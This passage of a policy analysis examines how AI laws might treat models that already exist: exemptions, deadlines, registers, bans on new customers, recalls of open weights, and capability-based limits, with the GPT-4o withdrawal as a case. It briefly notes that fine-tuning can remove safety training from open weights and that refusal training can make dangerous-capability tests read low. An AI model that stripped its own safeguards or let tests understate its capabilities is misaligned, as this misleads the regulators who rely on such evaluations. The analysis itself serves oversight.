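An exempt model's own score stays the same, but people can get more out of it as they learn how to use it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as giving a model a web browser, improving its prompts, or letting it choose among several answers. It estimates that, for most techniques, the developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power in training to get the same improvement, and for some more than twenty times as much. Fine-tuning, where a technique required it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

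Individual experiments show how large the gains can be:

- **Better tools.** Yang, Jimenez, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands for searching, editing and testing code. It solved 12.5% of a collection of real programming problems. The same model had solved 1.3% when it received the relevant files and had to answer in one go.
- **More attempts.** Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let an open-weight model try each of 300 programming problems up to 250 times. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56%.
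- **A little extra training.** Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned an open-weight model on 1,000 worked examples and made it think for longer before answering. On a 30-question mathematics competition, its score rose from 8 correct answers to 17.

None of these techniques required the developer's help. Tools and repeated attempts leave the weights unchanged, so an exemption attached to the model would presumably still apply. The extra training in *s1* was tiny compared with the original training, and far below the one-third threshold in the EU's guidelines on modified models.

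Muennighoff and colleagues had a newer Google model write the reasoning in the worked examples in *s1*. An old exempt model can therefore improve by learning from newer ones, even if those are subject to the rule.

But repeated attempts help most where a program can check the answers, as with code, and much less where someone has to judge which of 250 answers is right. The mathematics result depends on nine extra questions. A score of 12.5% was impressive in 2024, but newer models have since scored far higher. Better tools can close part of the gap between an old model and the leading model, but they improve the leading model too.

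The provider of a hosted model controls many of these improvements. OpenAI has been closing its self-service fine-tuning since May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs after 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned version also shuts down with the model it came from.

Nobody has that control over open-weight models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, or roughly 66,000 to 77,000 a year. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives a total of over 300,000, perhaps because it includes derivatives published elsewhere. Many derivatives add no ability and only compress a model so that it runs on cheaper machines, but this still makes an old model easier to use. Of the 28,531 published conversions of Qwen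 models to one popular compressed format, Alibaba's Qwen team made only 54.

### What other laws reach

Other laws still apply to the use and sale of a model that is exempt from an AI law. A person who uses an exempt model to commit fraud or break into a computer commits the same crime as someone who uses a new one. A company that makes false claims about an exempt product can still be liable for deceiving its customers.

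Regulators can use privacy law to restrict an existing hosted model quickly. At the end of March 2023, more than a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. It restored the service about a month later, after making changes. The authority could act because one company ran the model. If thousands of people had been running ChatGPT's weights on their own computers, the same order would have had little effect.

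Consumer protection law tends to work more slowly. From 2012 to 2020 the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system flagged many innocent customers. In December 2023, three years after Rite Aid had stopped using it, the Federal Trade Commission announced a five-year ban on the company's use of such technology. The agency relied on a general prohibition of unfair practices, which applied regardless of the system's age but had not prevented the harm during the eight years of use.

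Liability law lets victims claim compensation, but it can also have a cut-off date. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. The new directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 would therefore be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules but not from the new liability rules. An open-weight model from a volunteer group might be covered by neither.

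Exempt models are therefore still subject to other laws, though most of these apply only after something has gone wrong. They generally don't require a provider to test a model before release, document how it works, or report incidents to a regulator. An AI law that places such duties on companies rather than on individual models, as California's SB 53 partly does, still covers older models.

How much the exemption matters depends on the harm. Compensation works reasonably well if the victim knows what happened, can prove it, and has somebody solvent to sue. A rejected job applicant often doesn't know that software made the decision. After a catastrophe, the damage could exceed the assets of any company. If an anonymous user has altered an open-weight model, victims may have nobody to sue.

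### Copying instead of wear

The number of pre-ban magazines depended on a loss rate and on imports. The same calculation doesn't work for AI models, because their weights don't wear out and any copy can be used to make more.

The provider of a hosted model decides how many copies to run, so an annual loss rate doesn't describe the number in service well. That number can rise for months after the cut-off date as demand grows, and it falls to zero on the day the provider retires the model, apart from any capacity reserved for particular customers.

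If the exemption covers later copies, as the EU's does for high-risk systems, the equation for an open-weight model becomes:

next year's copies = this year's copies × (1 − share abandoned + new copies per existing copy)

Suppose 100,000 copies of a model are in service on the cut-off date, and users retire 40% of the copies in service each year. If people make 10 new copies a year for every 100 in service, the total shrinks by 30% a year, to about 17,000 after five years. If they make 50, it grows by 10% a year, to about 161,000.

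Steady growth for five years is unlikely, because interest in a model fades as better ones appear. Suppose the number of new copies per 100 falls from 80 in the first year to 50, 30, 15 and 5 in the next four. The total then peaks at 154,000 after two years and is still 68,000 after five. These numbers are invented, but Trišović found a similar pattern in science, where use of a model rises, peaks and then declines.

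| | Magazine | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it wear out? | Slowly, and owners can replace parts | No | No, though the computers and software around it age |
| Who can make another? | A factory, illegally after the ban | The provider | Anyone with a copy, at almost no cost |
| How does the stock end? | Loss, breakage and seizure | The provider shuts it down | Every holder would have to delete it |
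| Can it become more capable? | No | Yes, mostly through the provider | Yes, through anyone who improves it |

Model weights become harder to use as computers and programs change, but volunteers and companies maintain software that runs old models on new machines. Trišović notes that researchers can run archived open weights indefinitely with such software. A model's knowledge also goes out of date, but a web search tool can partly fix this.

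The number of copies of a model is a poor measure of how much people use it. One copy on a large group of rented computers can serve more people than thousands on private laptops, and most downloaded copies are probably unused. Regulators could better estimate how much exempt capability remains by measuring use, at least for models that companies run as a service. No such measurement exists for private copies. Even if use is low one year, it could rise again, because people need only one surviving file to start using the model again.

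## Deadlines, registers, transfer limits and withdrawal for existing AI models

Legislators have several options between permanently exempting existing models and banning them on the first day. They could set a date by which old models must comply, keep a register of them, stop providers from offering them to new customers, apply only some duties to them, or order their withdrawal. How well each option works depends mostly on who controls the model. A provider controls a hosted model, but nobody controls all the copies of an open-weight one. An embedded model comes inside a product that the customer keeps, such as a camera or a hospital scanner, and the maker can't always update it.

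### A fixed deadline

Companies that run hosted models already set deadlines for them. OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated or shut down, and a deprecated model works until an announced date. On 2 June 2026, the company announced that it would shut down a small image model on 1 December.

Providers now usually retire models within two years, so a two-year legal deadline would rarely change anything. A six-month deadline would force providers to make many models comply or retire them early, and early retirement would be hardest for small firms. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that a plugin on their site may run on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will stop offering to developers on 14 January 2027. A shop owner who doesn't know which model a plugin uses can't plan for that model's replacement.

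Embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, are harder to replace than some other models. Lists from two different models aren't comparable, so a firm that switches has to process its whole archive again. In response to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026, a developer asked for a year's warning before the company retires any embedding model.

For an open-weight model, the law has to specify who must meet the deadline. The developer can publish missing documents, but can't make anyone install a new version. A bank that runs the model on its own servers can test it, keep logs or replace it, and a regulator can check that the bank has done so. Private users would probably ignore the deadline. If a volunteer group made the model and has since broken up, nobody can write its documentation, so the bank might have to give up a model that works well.

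The maker of a connected camera can update its embedded model overnight by sending out new software, but a scanner with no network connection needs a visit from a technician. If the scanner's maker has gone out of business, the hospital may have to buy another scanner. A deadline for embedded models should therefore be longer or allow extensions, although either would leave patients exposed to the old software for longer.

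### A register of exempt models

The federal machine-gun register kept new guns from passing as old ones, and a register of AI models could keep new models from passing as old ones too. Each entry would need the model's name, its hash, the date of its first deployment and its uses. The register would have to close soon after the cut-off date, or providers could keep adding models. It would also show how many models are exempt, which nobody knows for the EU's high-risk systems.

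Registering a hosted model would take little work, but officials would still have to check that customers are using the registered version. For an open-weight model, one entry can cover every identical copy, but it can't cover altered copies or show how many copies exist.

Other techniques may help trace altered copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes ways to infer which original model a variant descends from, and proposals to map public collections of models into a searchable atlas. Developers can also embed a watermark that survives later changes to the weights, though this doesn't help with models already released without one. All of these methods need access to the altered model, so they can't find one on a private computer.

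Registering a model would cost a company little, but requiring a separate entry for every variant would burden students and hobbyists, who have published hundreds of thousands of variants. Registering each original model and treating its variants as a family would be more realistic.

A public list of capable exempt models could also help people who want to misuse them. This objection is weak for open-weight models, which are already easy to find. It is stronger if the entries describe a model's known faults, so officials could keep those descriptions confidential.

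### No new customers and no new copies

Microsoft already closes old models to new customers before it retires them. Its list of retirement dates for the OpenAI models on its cloud has a column headed "Deprecation Date (No New Customers)". For the first version of GPT-4o, that date was 13 May 2025, and standard deployments ended on 31 March 2026. For the roughly ten and a half months in between, only existing customers could use that version on Microsoft's cloud.

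If a law barred new customers from using an existing model, the number of customers would fall, but use might not. Suppose a model has 1,000 customers when the ban starts and 4% leave each month. After a year, 613 remain. If each has doubled its requests, total use has grown by 23%. One of those customers may also sell an app to a million people who never dealt with the provider. A ban on new customers therefore needs a limit on volume, or a ban on building new products with the old model.

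A ban on new customers would also favour established firms. A company that signed up before the cut-off date could keep using an old, cheap model, while a start-up would have to pay for a compliant one. The ban could also prevent researchers from repeating published studies, because they may be new customers. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers and found that 41.6% involved a model with a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. The ban would end new customers' access even earlier. An exception for research would probably do little harm, since most studies need few requests.

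For open-weight models, a ban on new copies would resemble Maryland's ban on transferring old magazines. Regulators can't see a file being copied between two laptops, but they could require websites to stop offering the files and cloud companies to stop installing them for customers. That would stop many casual users. It would also break automated systems that download the model each time they restart, until their owners saved their own copies.

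For physical products, a ban on new copies means that the maker has to stop selling non-compliant units, as EU product law normally requires. Software is harder because of how the EU counts copies. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats a company that first offers a program for download as placing "a virtually infinite number of copies" on the market that day. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the final guidance of 27 July 2026 also treats later downloads of the same version as part of the original release. A law meant to stop new copies of old software therefore has to do so explicitly.

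### Old products report, new products comply

The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) is the EU's cybersecurity law for connected hardware and software, from routers to phone apps. From 11 December 2027, makers of new products will have to use secure default settings, protect against unauthorised access, provide security updates and list the main software components. Article 69(2) exempts products that reached the market before that date from these requirements, unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

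Article 69(3) makes an exception for reporting. The reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover products of any age. A manufacturer has to report two kinds of event:

- an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that, on reliable evidence, an attacker has already used
- a severe incident that affects the product's security

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure is available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

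The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to submit reports on old products but not to repair them. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explains that a manufacturer may be unable even to investigate a flaw in an old product, because the tools for running that version may no longer exist and the staff who understood the code may have left. The manufacturer can still pass on what it has learned, and it must also warn affected users.

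This duty depends on what the manufacturer knows. The manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for problems or report attacks it knew about before 11 September. But Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. A small firm therefore needs someone who can recognise a serious event and report it within a day, but has little to do if none occurs.

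The Act's treatment of updates to old products is less settled. The Commission's FAQ gives the example of a television from mid-2027 whose manufacturer has to bring it into compliance after a 2029 update lets it control other devices in the home. But according to Orrick, the final guidance says that substantially modifying a product from before the deadline doesn't create a duty to bring the whole product into compliance. Neither document binds the courts, but the later position seems better because a company that has to redo only the part it changed has less reason to avoid updating an old product.

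An AI law could use the same division of duties, but it would need a wider scope. The Cyber Resilience Act generally excludes software that runs on the provider's computers and free open-source software that earns its supplier no money. With the same exclusions, an AI law would not cover most hosted models and many open-weight ones.

A reporting rule for AI models would also need a different definition of a reportable event. A flaw in ordinary software is usually specific, and the maker can repair it. People get around AI models' safeguards so often that a provider required to report every successful attempt would send regulators more reports than they could read. Reporting serious harm, or evidence of a serious attempt, would be more useful. California's SB 53 is closer to this, since its incident reporting covers only critical safety incidents.

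The EU's reporting duties are less than three months old, so there is no good evidence yet of how well they work. They also can't prevent the first attack or accident, though they can help others avoid the next one.

### Duties that an old model can meet

A developer can report incidents involving a model of any age, including an open-weight model it no longer controls. Evaluators can also test a model for as long as its weights exist. Once somebody has built the test, each run can be cheap, as on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network.

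A provider can add filters to a hosted model without retraining it. GPT-4o was sixteen months old in September 2025 when OpenAI confirmed that it might move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how this rerouting became part of the dispute over GPT-4o, so the safeguard had a drawback for users who wanted the old model's answers.

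Open-weight models are harder to make safer after release than closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies with closed models often combine safety training with content filters and enforcement of their usage policies. When someone downloads a model's weights, only the safety training comes with them, and fine-tuning can remove it. The user can run the model without a filter, and the developer has no account to close. A business that offers the model to customers could still add its own filter.

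The provider of a hosted image generator can mark each image as artificial before sending it. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described robust watermarking as infeasible for open-weight generators, because developers had no way to make a mark that users couldn't remove.

A developer that didn't record the sources of its training data in 2021 may never be able to recover them fully. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models let providers of older models disclose and justify such gaps instead of retraining. A law could let small developers do the same, though some would then report gaps because they preferred not to look for records they have.

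Even a duty that an old model can meet may not be worth the cost if the model will soon be retired. Suppose meeting it costs $60,000 at the start and $2,000 a month afterwards, and prevents harm worth $8,000 a month. The net gain after the starting cost is $6,000 a month, so the duty is worthwhile only if the model stays in service for more than ten months. If the provider plans to retire it in eight, the duty costs more than it saves. With a starting cost of $12,000, the break-even point would be two months.

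Retrofitting is probably cheapest for hosted models when the duty is to report, test or filter. It is most expensive when the duty concerns how developers trained the model, or when thousands of people would each have to change their own copy. The cost for embedded models falls between these and depends mainly on whether the maker can update them remotely.

### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

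OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how users may react when a provider removes a model they like. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Others wrote about the model as a friend.

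We can't tell from these percentages how common such reliance was among ChatGPT's users. The posts came from 381 accounts whose owners had all chosen to join a public campaign, and some may have exaggerated. The posts do suggest that a replacement with better test scores may not satisfy people who valued the old model's manner.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that few users still chose the model, and that it had used their feedback to give newer models more warmth and more adjustable personalities. Protests continued, but the company didn't reverse its decision. The notice and the better replacements may have helped it keep to that decision, though many users had also had six months to switch to another model.

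ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o in February, but OpenAI gave businesses that had built products on some versions of it almost a year longer. A regulator ordering a withdrawal could stagger it in the same way if the danger allowed, but even two weeks might be too long for a model that was helping people to make weapons.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions of GPT-4o before the February shutdown. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the campaign to save the model was still active eight months later, in October 2026, when a supporter asked OpenAI to publish the weights as an archive. The request covered only the finished model, not its training data or methods, and the supporter argued that OpenAI would then no longer have to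 run it.

Publishing the weights would help researchers as well as these users. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts about the campaign, and that analysis will be difficult to repeat exactly once OpenAI shuts the model down in January. But nobody can withdraw a model after its weights are published. A hosted model should therefore lose its exemption if its provider publishes the weights, at least when the model is capable enough to be dangerous. Giving researchers controlled access would preserve much of the scientific value with less risk.

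### Recalling weights that people already have

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The Act doesn't explain how a provider could recall weights that other people have downloaded.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for recalling model weights in 2025 or 2026, and most writing on the subject treats recall as impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, calls the release of weights irreversible. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) likewise says that once weights leak, the developer can no longer shut down systems that others build with them. Withdrawing a hosted model is therefore reliable only if nobody has stolen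 its weights.

The *Profile* recommends, based on US government guidance, that developers plan how they would announce a system's shutdown, including that of an open-source system. Developers would tell users why the system is ending, what they could use instead and whom to contact. For open weights, this would amount to a safety warning that responsible users might follow.

The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on possession would let police act on a prohibited model they came across, as California's ban does with magazines. But it wouldn't help them find the files, and it could turn researchers who had forgotten about an old download into offenders.

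A partial recall is more practical. Regulators could order websites to remove a model, cloud companies to stop running it and businesses to replace it. If an open-weight model ranks job applicants unfairly, these orders might end most of the harm, since employers are identifiable and usually obey the law. But a recall that misses a few hundred copies may do very little to stop one person from using the model to make a biological weapon. That kind of risk is better addressed before release, when the developer can still choose to offer only hosted or restricted access.

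### Exempting by capability instead of date

A law could instead base exemptions on what a model can do, whatever its age. For example, it might cover only models that can break into a defended network or give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. The owner of an old sentence-matching model would then have no new duties, and a developer couldn't get a dangerous model exempted by releasing it a week before the law took effect.

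The difficulty is measuring what a model can do. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task, and an old model succeeds in 8% of attempts. The model is below the limit on a single attempt, but over twenty independent attempts it has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92^20). The law would have to specify how many attempts, which tools and how much extra training testers may use, and real attackers wouldn't have to follow those limits.

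Developers would also benefit from a low score. A model might score low only because it was trained to refuse, so testers would need a version without safeguards. They can make one from open weights but would need the provider's cooperation for a hosted model.

Results also go out of date, because if somebody finds a better way to use an old model, it may cross the limit without any change to its weights. Retesting would catch this, but a small firm that had built a product on the model could suddenly have to comply because of a discovery made elsewhere. A grace period would give the firm time to adjust, but it would also leave the newly dangerous model exempt for a little longer.

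Computing power is a simpler measure, and SB 53 already uses it to define the models it covers. But it is only a rough guide to ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing power. Neither measure works well when the harm comes from how people use a model, as in hiring. Those cases call for a limit based on use, like the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

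Testing every company's copy would be wasteful and would burden small firms most. A public laboratory could instead test each widely used model once and publish the result, so businesses would only have to check a list. This would work best if old models kept their date-based exemption unless the laboratory found that they could do one of the listed dangerous things. Regulators would then need to test only the most capable old models, though they would still need some way to control the open-weight ones that failed.

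The five ways of limiting a date-based exemption would work roughly as follows for each kind of model:

| Option | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Embedded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Easy to enforce, but has little effect if it is longer than the model's normal service life | Can bind the developer and business users; hard to enforce against private users | Works if the maker can update the product; otherwise the customer may have to replace it |
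| Register | Cheap, but officials must check which version is running | Can identify the original and some variants, but can't count copies | Easy by product type; units already sold may be hard to find |
| No new customers or copies | Some providers already do this; needs a limit on volume too | Can stop websites and cloud companies from supplying it, but not private copying | Easy for physical units; copies of software need explicit wording |
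| Split duties | Reports, tests and filters are fairly cheap | Reports and tests are possible; only those who run a copy can add filters to it | Reports are possible; repairs depend on updates |
| Compulsory withdrawal | Fast, unless the weights have leaked; users who rely on the model bear the cost | Can remove easy sources and business uses, but not every copy | Possible by remote shutdown or product recall, often at high cost |
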